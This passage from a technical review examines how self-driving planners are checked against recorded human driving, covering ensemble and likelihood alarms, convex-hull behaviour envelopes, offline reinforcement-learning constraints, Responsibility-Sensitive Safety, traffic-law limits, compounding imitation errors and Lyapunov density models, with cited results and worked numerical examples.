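To test the method, the team built CARNOVEL, a set of driving tasks in the CARLA simulator. The team trained the planners in one town and then tested them on kinds of road that town did not have, such as roundabouts, hills and turns that are not at right angles. The table shows the percentage of journeys completed without an infraction, with standard errors. The "one model" row is the deep imitative model.

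| Planning rule | Abnormal turns | Hills | Roundabouts | Busy town |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 74 ± 11 | 70 ± 11 | 20 ± 9 | 47 ± 15 |
| Best case of the ensemble | 69 ± 9 | 75 ± 0 | 6 ± 10 | 51 ± 21 |
| Average | 84 ± 14 | 98 ± 8 | 38 ± 6 | 65 ± 23 |
| Worst case | 87 ± 14 | 88 ± 13 | 42 ± 6 | 63 ± 5 |

Worst-case planning succeeded on 87% of abnormal turns, compared with 74% for the single model, and on 42% of roundabout journeys, compared with 20%. The best-case rule, which uses the highest score any model gives a plan, did no better overall than a single model. The gain therefore seems to come from using cautious scoring rules rather than from having more models.

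The standard errors are large, though. On abnormal turns, the difference of 13 points is smaller than the standard error of the worst-case result alone, and the number of infractions per kilometre hardly differed. The evidence is stronger for roundabouts, where the difference is about twice the combined standard error, but worst-case planning still failed on more than half of those journeys. On hills, only the averaging rule beats the single model by a margin that large relative to the standard error.

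Filos and colleagues also tried searching only a fixed library of 64 typical plans. This search ran 20 times faster and worked as well on familiar roads, but was noticeably worse on unfamiliar ones. The library held only movements from the training town, so it presumably lacked the curve of a roundabout.

To test whether the scores could warn of a crash, the team collected 50 scenes for each method in which that method later crashed, and recorded its score four seconds before impact. The ensemble's variance was a useful warning, but the single model's negative log-likelihood was not, since it was much the same for plans that led to crashes as for other plans. One likely reason is that the planner searches for the plan its model scores highest, so even a plan that leads to a crash tends to have a good score.

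This is a small test, and each method was judged on its own crashes. The demonstrator was CARLA's rule-based autopilot, as it was for the deep imitative model, so the score in these experiments measures how likely the autopilot is to make a movement. Human drivers vary more, and the probability density of their movements is presumably harder to learn. Filos and colleagues also tested their planning rules on human driving in nuScenes, where the worst-case rule reduced the average displacement error in Boston from 3.64 to 3.29 metres. But that test was open-loop, had no deliberate distribution shift and did not evaluate the alarm.

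### Models that agree and are wrong

The main weakness of the alarm is that models can agree without any relevant data. *Shifts* (2021) introduced a dataset of the same name, with 600,000 scenes of real traffic recorded by Yandex's self-driving vehicles, and tested versions of RIP on it. The networks forecast the motion of other vehicles rather than planning for the ego vehicle, but they were of the same type. Their uncertainty scores distinguished new cities and weather from dry days in Moscow no better than chance (AUROC of 49% to 53%), and using five models instead of one did not help.

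The researchers suggest that traffic may be so hard to predict everywhere that the scores are high in familiar scenes too. But the gradient score of De Vita and colleagues did much better on the same data, so the new conditions are detectable. The ensembles were still somewhat useful, because discarding the most uncertain forecasts left a lower error with five models than with one, though this was partly because the combined forecasts were more accurate to begin with.

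An experiment outside driving shows in more detail how agreement can mislead. In *Nothing to Disagree About*, Khan and Šiljak (2026) trained three networks to predict what happens when a simulated robot pushes a block. The researchers then made changes partway through the task and compared each run with an otherwise identical one without the change.

| Change | Prediction error | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
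| Slippery floor | × 2.79 | × 0.77 |
| More friction between robot and block | × 1.45 | × 1.07 |
| Sudden shove to the block, at the moment it happens | × 11.2 | × 1.00 |

On the slippery floor, the predictions became much worse while the networks agreed more than before. An alarm based on disagreement would have gone off in 2% of runs, below its 5% false-alarm rate. A change in the lighting, which did not affect the physics, raised disagreement more than any change in friction did.

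The networks received the robot's own velocity, and Khan and Šiljak found that they did not use how the block responded to being pushed. A slippery floor would change that response, so all three networks failed to register it. Adding more varied networks would not solve this, because they would all leave out the same evidence. The difference between each prediction and the next camera image roughly doubled on the slippery floor, but it can be measured only after the event.

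A driving ensemble could fail in the same way on ice if its models judge the vehicle's motion from its speed and position but not from how it responds to the brakes. This is only an analogy, since the experiment did not involve driving, but it fits Li and colleagues' objection that an ensemble cannot respond to features its members never learned.

Networks in an ensemble can also agree because training leads them to similar solutions. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) found this in graph networks, which represent data as connected points. The ensemble members started with different parameters but made very similar predictions, even under covariate shift, where their errors grew. Some traffic-forecasting networks are graph networks, including the one De Vita and colleagues used on Argoverse.

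High disagreement can also be misleading. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) proves that, where the data do not determine the prediction, disagreement increases with the variation in the ensemble's starting parameters. A threshold set for one ensemble may therefore not suit another with the same design and recordings.

The survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) reports that ensembles beat other approximate methods of estimating a network's uncertainty in several independent benchmarks, including at OOD detection. The advantage shrinks once developers calibrate the individual networks. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), a study of networks that replace engineering simulations, notes that disagreement among an ensemble's networks involves no explicit comparison with the training inputs. A density model of the scene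 makes that comparison, and its failures only partly overlap with an ensemble's, which is a reason to run both rather than rely on disagreement alone to check the scene.

### Correct manoeuvres that score low

A safe plan can also get a low score. Suppose a delivery van blocks the lane, and 95 of 100 drivers wait behind it while 5 pass it safely. A model that matched these frequencies exactly would give passing a log probability of −3.0 and waiting −0.05. A check that rejects any movement made by fewer than one driver in ten would therefore reject passing. More recordings would not help, because the model's estimate of how often drivers pass is already correct, and that frequency doesn't measure how safe passing is.

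In other cases a plan scores low because the model has too little data. Nearly all drivers may mount the kerb to let an ambulance through a narrow street, so the true p(y | x) is high. But if the recordings contain only two or three such scenes, the model's estimate will come mostly from ordinary streets, where hardly anyone mounts the kerb. More recordings would correct this score. The worst-case rule probably makes the problem worse, since one model that has not learned the manoeuvre is enough to give it a low score.

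Driving logs add to the difficulty. *Beyond a Single Human Demonstration* (Rao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) notes that a log contains only one movement per scene, so other feasible choices have neither a path to imitate nor a label for their quality. A density model has to infer from similar scenes that those choices were acceptable.

*Validity Learning on Failures* (Arasteh, Elmahgiubi and colleagues, 2024) trains a planner that gives each candidate plan a probability. Training raises the total probability of all candidates that avoid collisions, stay on the road, obey the traffic rules, remain comfortable and make progress, whereas ordinary imitation raises the probability of only the candidate closest to the expert's path. If three candidates have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and the first two are valid, the training loss is −log 0.8, however the planner divides the 0.8 between them.

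In 220 short CARLA scenarios, the imitation planner succeeded in 48.69% and the planner with validity learning in 72.25%. Most of the gain came from training on scenes in which the planner had failed, rather than from accepting several good answers. When validity learning was applied only to the expert's own scenes, the success rate was 49.23%, almost the same as for imitation. The failure scenes have no expert path to imitate, but validity learning made it possible to train on them.

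Another option is to score where a plan leads instead of how common it is. *SAFARI* (Di Palo and Johns, 2020) does this for robot arms. One network predicts the states that the robot's next actions would produce, and an autoencoder scores how familiar each state is. If the autoencoder's average error is too high, the robot stops. In driving, such a check might accept an unusual swerve around a fallen crate because the car ends up back in its lane, and reject an ordinary-looking movement that leads to an unfamiliar state. However, the check relies on a learned prediction of what the actions will do, and that prediction is also extrapolation when the current scene is unfamiliar.

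### Plan likelihood in newer planners

Planners from 2025 and 2026 often produce many candidate plans and choose among them by predicted quality. *Zero-Human Demonstration End-to-end Autonomous Driving with Trajectory Scorer* (2025) describes how this approach developed. Early scorers rated candidates by their distance from the path the human driver took. Later ones added rule-based measures, such as whether the plan leads to a collision, but still relied heavily on imitation. The paper's own planner uses no human demonstrations and learns by reinforcement learning.

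Other designs still use human demonstrations but give them a smaller part in the final choice. *CLOVER* (2026) uses one network to propose paths and another to rank them by their predicted scores on several planning metrics. A rule-based evaluator provides the correct scores during training but is not needed on the road. *PlanWAM* (2026) scores 64 candidates on collisions, staying within the drivable area, time to collision, progress, direction of travel and comfort. The planner in *SparseDriveV2* (2026) picks from a fixed set of paths, and closeness to human driving is only one of the possible criteria, along with safety and traffic rules.

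This addresses part of the problem of rare manoeuvres, since a scorer of this kind need not mark down passing the delivery van just because few drivers do it. Rao and colleagues create examples for it by smoothly bending each recorded path into alternatives and simulating them against the recorded traffic. The other vehicles in those simulations repeat their recorded movements, so the scores cannot reflect how drivers would have reacted to the different path.

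Likelihood has not disappeared from newer planners, but it has moved to the stage that generates the plans. A diffusion planner starts from random noise and refines it step by step into a plan, which amounts to drawing a sample from a learned p(y | x). A survey, *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026), describes how developers can steer Diffusion Planner towards safer, smoother or faster driving without retraining it. At each step, the program adds a push towards plans that meet the extra aim. The resulting direction is the gradient of:

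log p(y | x) + log p(aim | y, x)

This is the same kind of sum as in the deep imitative model. But this method generates a human-like plan without computing its density, so there is no number that could trigger an alarm. Getting one would take an additional calculation, similar to REDOUBT's for scenes. A planner that has learned a distribution of human plans can also still fail on unfamiliar roads, as Diffusion Planner's results in Munich showed.

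*DriveTTO* (2026) moves further from the demonstrations by searching for better plans around the ones a trained planner proposes. Its results favour combining this search with an explicit decision about when to replace the current plan. That decision needs a score that is accurate for plans the original planner did not propose. The factorisation argument applies to such scores too. A network that predicts collisions from a scene and a plan is trained on particular pairs of the two. In a work zone unlike any in its training data, its prediction that a plan is safe is as much an extrapolation as a high p(y | x).

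## Drawing a boundary around human driving

A likelihood model gives every plan a score, and the developer has to decide which scores are too low. Another kind of check uses the demonstrations to build a behaviour envelope, an estimate of the set of movements human drivers make in a given situation, and raises an alarm if the plan lies outside it. This check treats all plans inside the boundary alike, so how well it works depends almost entirely on where the boundary is.

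### Density, support and sample constraints

Many ideas about such boundaries come from offline reinforcement learning, in which a program uses fixed recordings, without trying any actions itself, to learn which actions earn a high total reward (a numerical measure of success). The program can badly overestimate the reward from actions that the recordings don't contain, so it has to stay close to the recorded ones in some sense. Mao, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Neighborhood-Constrained Q Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, sort existing methods by the constraint each one uses. Let π(a | s) be the probability that the learned planner takes action a in situation s, and β(a | s) the probability that a recorded driver does.

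- A density constraint keeps the two distributions close overall: D(π, β) ≤ ε, where D measures the difference between them.
- A support constraint allows any action with more than a minimal density among drivers: β(a | s) > ε.
- A sample constraint allows only recorded actions, so the pair (s, a) must be in the data.

Suppose a car comes up behind a slow lorry on a motorway, and the next lane is free. Among recorded drivers, 90% brake and follow the lorry, 8% change lanes at the last moment, 2% change lanes early and smoothly, and none pass on the hard shoulder. The early, smooth lane change is the best choice. The density constraint in the table limits the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of log(π/β) over the planner's own choices, to 0.5.

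| Movement | Share of drivers | Density: how often the planner may choose it | Support, with a 1% threshold | Sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the lorry | 90% | Always | Allowed | Only as recorded |
| Change lanes late | 8% | Up to about 45% of the time | Allowed | Only as recorded |
| Change lanes early | 2% | Up to about 27% of the time | Allowed | Only as recorded |
| Pass on the hard shoulder | 0% | Never | Not allowed | Not allowed |

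A planner that always changed lanes early would have a divergence of log(1/0.02), or 3.9, far above the limit. One that always followed the lorry would have a divergence of 0.1. The density rule penalises the early lane change because it is rare, just as a likelihood check can reject passing a delivery van that blocks the lane.

Mao and colleagues prove that a planner under a density constraint can outperform the recorded drivers' average by at most 2R√ε/(1 − γ)², where R is the highest reward per step and γ is the weight of each step relative to the one before. But the bound is very loose. With γ = 0.99, it rules out nothing unless ε is below about 0.000025, so the practical case against density constraints depends on experiments.

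Singh, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Offline RL with Realistic Datasets*, argue that density constraints cause trouble when drivers vary more in some situations than in others. Nearly everyone stops at a red light, but at a motorway merge some drivers join quickly and safely while many hesitate or merge dangerously. A density constraint tight enough for the red light forces the planner to copy the poor merges too. The researchers tested this in a maze with narrow corridors, where the recorded behaviour was consistent, and wide rooms, where it was haphazard. Two density-based methods got stuck in the rooms, and with looser constraints they hit the corridor walls. A method that approximates a support constraint reached the goal in 80% of attempts. Density constraints still do well on standard benchmarks, where behaviour varies about equally everywhere.

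Support constraints need an accurate estimate of β, especially near the threshold. *Policy Constraint by Only Support Constraint for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Gao, Guo and colleagues, 2025) applies no penalty inside the support and a fixed penalty outside it, so a small error in the estimate can switch the whole penalty on or off. A support constraint also allows the late lane change as freely as the early one. In training, the reward steers the planner towards the better of the two, but a runtime check based only on support would accept both.

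A sample constraint avoids estimating β but cannot generalise. If the recorded lane changes began 60 and 80 metres behind the lorry, it forbids one that begins at 70 metres. Real road scenes never repeat exactly, so a literal sample check would reject every plan. Mao and colleagues therefore propose a neighbourhood constraint, which allows any action within a chosen distance of a recorded one. With enough data, the neighbourhoods approximate the support, but the amount of data the proof requires grows steeply with the number of values that describe an action. Halving the distance takes at least 4 times as much data for two values and about 10²⁴ times as much for the 80 coordinates of a plan in the deep imitative model. The true requirement is surely much lower, because real plans are smooth and their coordinates are therefore far from independent.

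### Sets built from recorded drivers

Khan, Thorpe and Fridovich-Keil (2024), in *Act Natural! Projecting Autonomous System Trajectories Into Naturalistic Behavior Sets*, reduce the problem to two dimensions by checking one position at a time. They used inD, a set of drone recordings of four German intersections. Their method has four steps:

1. Select the vehicles that start in one marked area and end in another, so that all of them are performing the same task.
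2. Start a clock for each vehicle when it first appears, and collect the positions of all the vehicles at each time t.
3. Draw the convex hull N_t of those positions, which is the shape a rubber band would take if stretched around them.
4. Accept a plan if its position y_t lies in N_t at every time t.

Each hull has straight edges, so the test is a list of linear inequalities, G_t y_t ≤ h_t, with one row for each edge. If a plan fails, the method projects it onto the set, which means finding the closest plan that passes. It looks for the forces u_t that minimise

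‖ξ_a − ξ‖²

where ξ_a is the original plan and ξ the corrected one. The corrected plan has to start from the same state, stay inside the hulls and obey x_{t+1} = A x_t + B u_t, the equation of motion of a simple point mass. Because the inequalities and the equation of motion are linear, a standard solver can find the best correction efficiently.

The first test used 39 vehicles on a curved road. The hulls started compact and lengthened along the lane because the drivers had different speeds. At the sharpest part of the bend, the hulls covered the outside of the lane but not the inside. Khan and colleagues then projected a plan that went straight at constant speed and came unusually close to the median. The projection bent the plan around the outside of the curve, as the human drivers had done. In the second test, with 49 vehicles on a street lined with parked cars, the hulls lay further from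 the parked cars, although nobody had programmed a rule about them.

These demonstrations cover two stretches of road, and the team did not measure how many new human drivers the sets would accept, how many bad plans they would catch, or what happens when the corrected plans steer a vehicle. A rough calculation suggests many false alarms. Suppose the hull around 40 drivers' positions has eight corners. If one driver is removed at random and the hull is redrawn around the other 39, the chance that the removed driver was at a corner, and so falls outside the new hull, is 8 in 40. A new driver would therefore have about a 20% chance of falling outside a 39-vehicle hull at a single moment, and a higher chance over a whole journey.

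The hulls for the latest time steps are the least reliable because most vehicles have already left the recorded area. The method keeps drawing hulls until fewer than three vehicles remain, so the last ones may describe only the slowest few drivers. One erratic driver can also greatly enlarge a hull, though developers can remove outliers first. The sets apply only to the lane where the recordings were made, so a vehicle on an unrecorded street would have no set to check against. Even where a set exists, checking each position separately does not show whether the whole movement resembles human driving, and this problem grows with time.

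### When drivers pass on either side

A convex set contains every point on the straight line between any two of its members. If half the drivers pass one metre to the left of a pothole's centre and half pass one metre to the right, the convex hull of their paths also contains a path straight through the pothole. Projection therefore leaves a plan to drive through it unchanged. If the obstacle were a fallen crate, the check would allow a collision that every recorded driver avoided.

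Khan and colleagues raise the pothole example, and their method only partly avoids the problem. Sorting vehicles by where they start and end separates left turns from right turns, but not two ways around an obstacle in the same lane. The hulls for the busy street have a similar flaw. Some drivers went straight through the intersection while others waited for people to cross, so the later hulls stretch from before the intersection to the end of the lane. The hulls don't depend on whether anyone is crossing, so a plan to drive on could pass the check with a pedestrian in the way.

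The researchers suggest, but have not built, a version with several hulls, such as one for each side of the pothole, in which the solver chooses between them. The choice would turn an easy optimisation problem into a harder one with yes-or-no variables. It would also have to hold for the whole manoeuvre, since a plan that switched sides halfway could still hit the pothole. Each hull would be based on fewer drivers. A likelihood model with several peaks, like the deep imitative model, can represent both sides without separate hulls. *DRIVE* (2025) also replaces the hard boundary with a probability, learned from demonstrations, that a constraint applies at each place. In tests on inD, the areas it marked as off limits came to match the real obstacles closely as training went on.

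### Plans that suit the driver but not the traffic

Even a perfectly drawn envelope for the ego vehicle can accept a plan that doesn't fit what the other vehicles are doing. In October 2026, Selim, Cipriani and Johansson (2026), in *Beyond Policy Support*, gave this problem a precise form. Let e be the ego vehicle's recorded movement, o the recorded movement of the surrounding vehicles, and ê a new plan for the ego vehicle in the same scene s. The loss of support from replacing e with ê is:

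log [p(e, o | s) / p(ê, o | s)] = log [p(e | s) / p(ê | s)] + log [p(o | s, e) / p(o | s, ê)]

The first term on the right compares how common the two ego movements are. The second, which Selim and colleagues call interaction distribution shift, compares how well each ego movement fits the other vehicles' movements.

Suppose half of all drivers join a motorway ahead of an approaching car and half wait for it to pass. When they wait, the car keeps its speed 95% of the time. When they pull in ahead, it keeps its speed 5% of the time and otherwise brakes. In one recording, the driver waited and the car kept its speed. For a plan to pull in ahead instead, the first term is log(0.5/0.5), which is zero, because both choices are equally common. The second term is log(0.95/0.05), or about 2.9. A check on the ego vehicle alone would not flag pulling in ahead of a car that isn't slowing down as unusual.

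Estimating these densities directly would be difficult, so the team trains two classifiers. The first separates recorded pairs of ego and surrounding movements from pairs in which the planner's plan replaces the recorded ego movement. The second separates recorded ego movements from the same plans, without using the surrounding movements as input. Subtracting the second classifier's score from the first's leaves only the fit between the plan and the surrounding movements. The proof assumes ideal classifiers and requires training both on the same set of plans, because a difference between the sets would distort the result.

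Selim and colleagues used this measure as a penalty while training a planner by offline reinforcement learning. The table compares the same network's average nuPlan scores after training with imitation alone, with reward but no interaction penalty, and with both reward and the penalty.

| Test scenarios | Imitation | Reward only | Reward and interaction penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard, others do not react | 78.42 | 78.75 | 78.34 |
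| Hard, others react | 68.21 | 70.07 | 72.87 |
| Random, others do not react | 91.98 | 90.74 | 93.33 |
| Random, others react | 82.71 | 83.02 | 86.34 |

The penalty added about three points in both tests with reactive traffic, where one would expect it to matter most. The averages cover ten checkpoints, apparently from one training run, so they do not show how much results vary between runs.

On InterPlan, a set of harder interactive scenarios, the new planner scored 62.7 overall, compared with 61.82 for the next best, Flow Planner. It did better with jaywalkers (51.1 against 43.57) and in heavy traffic (70.2 against 67.21). It did much worse when the vehicle had to nudge around an obstruction (51.8 against 72.96), a kind of manoeuvre that drivers rarely make, and the paper doesn't explain why. The team also ran the planner on a full-size truck on a snow-covered test track, where it followed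 other vehicles, handled overtaking and drove around bends. They describe these runs as qualitative evidence and give no scores.

The method needs the surrounding vehicles' future movements, which are known in a recording but would have to be forecast on the road, so it cannot yet serve as a runtime check. The measure also penalises any change in how other drivers behave, even a harmless one. Averaged over the traffic's possible movements, it equals the difference between their behaviour after the recorded movement and their behaviour after the new plan. Pulling in ahead of an approaching car therefore counts as a large shift even if its driver would willingly have made room.

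### Limits from physics and traffic law

A developer can also set limits that are not based on human behaviour. The best-known example is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), developed at Mobileye, a supplier of driver-assistance and self-driving systems. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) starts from the legal duty to take reasonable care. The aim is for the vehicle never to cause an accident and to allow for reasonable mistakes by others. It cannot avoid every accident, since a car boxed in on all sides cannot escape if another one swerves into it.

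For a car following another, RSS requires a gap of at least:

d = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)² / (2b) − v_f² / (2B)

Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's response time. The formula assumes the worst case: the front car brakes at its maximum rate B, while the rear car accelerates at rate a until it responds and then brakes at only b. If both cars travel at 30 m/s (108 km/h), with ρ = 0.5 s, a = 2 m/s², b = 4 m/s² and B = 8 m/s², the gap has to be at least 79 metres. If b is 6 m/s² instead, 39 metres is enough.

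A similar rule applies to sideways distance. *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) explains that a situation counts as dangerous only when both distances are too small, so cars can travel side by side in separate lanes. When a situation is dangerous, the vehicle must make a prescribed response, such as braking, which *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022) notes can be quite harsh.

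The formula works even if nobody has recorded the other car or driven the road before, provided that the sensors detect the car and the parameters are right. The parameters can be fitted to human driving, but *VLM-CASE* (2026) cites studies in which values fitted to average drivers could be too risky in bad conditions and too cautious in good ones. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted developers to agree on the values with regulators.

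Traffic law sets further limits, but a program needs them in a precise form. *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll, 2020) translates German motorway rules into temporal logic, a language for statements about what must hold at every moment. Each rule takes the form "always, if these conditions hold, the vehicle does this", with exceptions included in the conditions. For example, vehicles must keep right except in dense traffic. The law gives no figure for "dense", however. Two of the rules also conflict, because traffic on the main carriageway has priority but must let vehicles merge in turn where a lane ends.

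The law also sometimes refers to human ability. UN Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, includes a model of a "careful and competent" human driver, according to *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024). This model sets a standard for human driving, whereas an envelope learned from recordings describes what drivers actually do. The table shows how the limits can differ.

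| Plan | Envelope of recorded driving | RSS distance rules | Traffic law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping on an open motorway | Rejects | Accept, since the car behind has to keep its distance | Rejects |
| Following 45 metres behind at 108 km/h | Accepts if it is common | Accept or reject, depending on b | Depends on the braking that the law assumes |
| Rolling through a stop sign at an empty junction | Accepts if it is common | Accept | Rejects |
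| Braking at full force for a child | Rejects if nobody in the recordings did so | Accept | Accepts |

### Speeding, short gaps and rolling stops

Recorded driving contains plenty of rule-breaking. In *Quantification of Actual Road User Behavior*, Bogdoll, Nekolla and colleagues (2022) measured it in the Waymo Open Motion dataset, which covers six American cities. They scored speed as the limit divided by the vehicle's speed, capped at 1. Drivers kept strictly to the limit a little over 60% of the time, and rarely drove more than a third above it (a score below 0.75). These results exclude vehicles travelling at less than 80% of the limit, so they describe traffic that was free to speed.

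Drivers were less strict about following distance. Only a little over half always kept the recommended three-second gap, and about a fifth averaged less than 2.25 seconds. A gap of two and a half seconds is hardly reckless, but an envelope built from these recordings would also accept the shorter gaps.

Some common human driving habits are illegal, and a car that copies them may have to be recalled. Tesla's *Update Vehicle Firmware to Disable FSD Beta "Rolling Stop" Functionality* describes a feature of its Full Self-Driving software that let cars go through all-way stops without halting under certain conditions. AP reported that the cars could do so at up to 5.6 miles per hour and that the recall, in early 2022, covered nearly 54,000 vehicles. Tesla knew of no crashes caused by the feature. The feature was programmed rather than learned from recordings, but a check against human behaviour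 would probably have allowed it because human drivers often do the same.

Khan and colleagues discuss a similar case, an intersection where drivers regularly ignore the stop sign. They propose adding the legal requirement to the projection as a further constraint. This works for clear rules such as stop signs but is harder for speed, because a car that never exceeds the limit may disrupt traffic that does, and Bogdoll and colleagues see small deviations as part of what keeps traffic flowing.

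### Missing emergencies

Emergency manoeuvres are the most serious gap in the recordings. *WOD-E2E* (2025) describes how Waymo searched 6.39 million miles of driving logs for rare and challenging situations. Only 0.1% of the miles met the criteria, and 0.03% remained after a final filter. Most of these were not emergencies, because the criteria also covered complicated intersections and scenes that are hard for the sensors. *Latent World Models for Automated Driving* (2026) calls collisions, near-misses and extreme cut-ins "exceedingly sparse" in real logs.

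An envelope built from driving data without emergencies can reject the one plan that would prevent a crash. Suppose a child runs out 15 metres ahead of a car travelling at 50 km/h. Braking at 8 m/s², the car stops in about 12 metres. If the recorded drivers never braked harder than 3 m/s², a check on braking would flag the emergency stop, and projecting the plan into the envelope would lengthen the stopping distance to 32 metres. The position hulls of Khan and colleagues could fail in a similar way. A car that brakes to a halt soon falls behind the slowest recorded driver, and projection would then move its planned positions forwards, towards the child. Khan and colleagues note that developers can add safety constraints, and this example shows that those constraints have to take precedence over the ones derived from human driving.

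Recording more ordinary driving would fill the gap in data on critical situations very slowly, and there is little other data. *Modeling driver's evasive behavior during safety-critical lane changes* (2022) reports that most models of how drivers avoid crashes come from simulators or test tracks, where people may not react as they would on the road. *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) found little research on what drivers can do in critical situations. Human reactions are also not necessarily the best ones, since braking is the most common response even where braking and steering together could make a crash less likely.

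Exempting all hard manoeuvres from the check would not be safe. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) tested planners in simulated scenarios derived from real crashes. A language model evaluated the planners, and the weaknesses it reported included jerky and unstable evasive manoeuvres at high speed. A swerve that avoids one car can send the vehicle out of control or into another car. Mobileye's rule requires a vehicle to veer into the next lane to avoid a crash, even across lane markings, provided that this does not cause a different collision.

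Emergency manoeuvres can instead be computed, so they do not have to resemble anything in the recordings of human driving. *Fail-Safe Adversarial Generative Imitation Learning* (2022) trains a planner to imitate human drivers but takes its emergency braking and evasive paths from a controller that calculates them from the vehicle's dynamics. It then compares these paths with the areas that other vehicles could reach in the worst case.

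## How a planner can pass the check and still leave human behaviour

A check against human driving evaluates one plan at a time, but a drive consists of thousands of plans. Even if every plan passes, the vehicle can end up somewhere a human driver would not have gone, because small deviations add up or because an ordinary movement leads to a situation that no ordinary movement can resolve. A planner that searches for high reward makes this worse, since the search tends to find plans that the check accepts by mistake.

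### Small deviations that add up

Suppose a car follows another at 108 km/h with a gap of 45 metres. In any one second, 5% of human drivers let such a gap shrink by half a metre, and the check accepts any movement at least that common. A planner that lets the gap shrink by half a metre every second passes each time, and after a minute the gap is 15 metres. If a human driver's choices from one second to the next were independent, the chance of 60 such choices in a row would be about 10⁻⁷⁸. Real choices are not independent, but very few drivers would close in so steadily. A scene check might respond to the short gap, but only once the car is too close.

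Learned planners drift like this unintentionally, because each error changes the next scene. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, point out that in some tasks errors compound as fast as the T²ε bound allows. In one example they cite, a program predicts each item of a sequence from the item before. Its error rate is 0.1% when the previous item is correct, but it makes about 4.7 mistakes per 100 items when it relies on its own predictions. If mistakes didn't lead to more mistakes, it would average 0.1 per 100.

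The growth depends on how easy it is to recover from a mistake. Let u be the most that one mistake can add to the total penalty if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. A planner with error rate ε in the situations that it reaches by its own driving has an extra penalty of at most uTε. On a wide, empty road, an expert corrects a small drift within seconds, so u is small, but on a narrow bridge u may be large.

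To get a low error rate in those situations, the planner has to train on them. In DAgger, which Ross and colleagues introduced, the current planner drives, the expert gives the right action for each situation the planner reaches, and the planner retrains on all the data collected so far. The added data could also help the check, because it shows how humans recover from positions they seldom get into.

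Letting an unfinished planner drive on a real road to collect its mistakes is dangerous. *Stability-Aware Imitation Learning from Model Predictive Control for Autonomous Vehicle Lateral Control* (2026) therefore lets only controllers with a proof of stability collect data, and uses a small vehicle on an indoor track. *Rectify, Don't Regret* (2026) needs no expert because it compares predictions made from drifted positions with the recorded future. It warns that some training methods may teach a model to adjust its earlier predictions to make the next position easier to predict from, rather than to recover.

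Errors can grow even faster when actions vary continuously, as steering and acceleration do. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that the growth can be exponential in the number of steps. A deviation that grows by 5% per step is 131 times its original size after 100 steps and about 17,300 times after 200, whereas a quadratic bound only quadruples between 100 and 200 steps.

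This can happen even if the system damps out disturbances by itself and the expert acts smoothly and consistently. The proof uses two systems, where a correction that steadies one makes the other unstable. The demonstrations don't reveal which one the planner is controlling, and the planner can't imitate the expert well without making corrections. The argument depends on the planner not knowing how the system responds. Engineers know a good deal about how cars respond, so a car is probably not the worst case.

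In a simulation of a system designed to be hard, plain behavioural cloning accumulated large errors. A diffusion policy did better, and it improved further when it carried out four or eight actions between observations. Sending no commands caused larger errors at first, but they did not accumulate, and this approach outperformed every learned policy.

Simchowitz and colleagues also prove that plain cloning works if the demonstrations are spread out enough. For driving, this suggests that recordings of people drifting a little within the lane and correcting themselves are more useful than recordings of people holding the centre line. An envelope built only from centre-line recordings would contain no information about how humans get back to the centre.

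### Ordinary actions with no ordinary way out

On a short slip road onto a busy motorway, drivers commonly accelerate alongside a lorry. If no gap opens before the slip road ends, some stop, some continue along the hard shoulder and some force their way in, so no single movement is common. Slowing down early to join behind the lorry is less common, but it leads only to ordinary situations.

Kang, Gradu and colleagues (2022), in *Lyapunov Density Models*, developed a score that takes such dead ends into account. Let P(s, a) be the density of situation s together with action a in the recordings, and let f(s, a) be the situation that follows. A Lyapunov density model is a continuous function G that meets two conditions for every s and a:

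- G(s, a) ≥ −log P(s, a), so a low score guarantees a high density now.
- There is a next action a′ with G(f(s, a), a′) ≤ G(s, a), so the score never has to rise.

The name comes from Lyapunov functions, which control engineers use to prove that a controller can hold a system near a resting point. Many functions meet the two conditions, and the one that forbids the least is:

G(s₀, a₀) = min over a₁, a₂, … of [ max over t ≥ 0 of −log P(s_t, a_t) ]

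For each possible series of later actions, the maximum picks out the moment with the lowest density. The minimum then picks out the series for which that lowest density is highest. G is therefore the negative logarithm of the lowest density the vehicle will have to pass through if it makes the best choices from then on.

Suppose accelerating alongside the lorry (action 1) has a density of 0.5 now, but the best action after it has a density of only 0.01. Joining behind the lorry (action 2) has a density of 0.2 now and at every later step. With a density limit of 0.1, a check accepts scores up to −log 0.1 = 2.30.

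| | Density now | Lowest density later | −log P now | G | One-step check | Lyapunov density model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action 1 | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.69 | 4.61 | Accepts | Rejects |
| Action 2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.61 | 1.61 | Accepts | Accepts |

To compute G, a program starts with G(s, a) = −log P(s, a) and applies this backup rule again and again:

G(s, a) ← max{ −log P(s, a), min over a′ of γ · G(f(s, a), a′) }

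With γ = 1, the scores converge to the values given by the min-max formula. Action 1 begins at 0.69, and the best action after it scores 4.61, so the first round raises action 1 to 4.61. Each round carries information back one step, so a dead end ten steps ahead takes ten rounds to affect the current score. In practice, a neural network learns G from recorded transitions.

The guarantee follows from the two conditions. If G(s, a) is at most −log c, the current density is at least c, and some next action also has a score of at most −log c. The same argument applies at every later step, so the vehicle can keep the density at or above c indefinitely. The theorem guarantees only that such actions exist, and the planner still has to choose one at every step.

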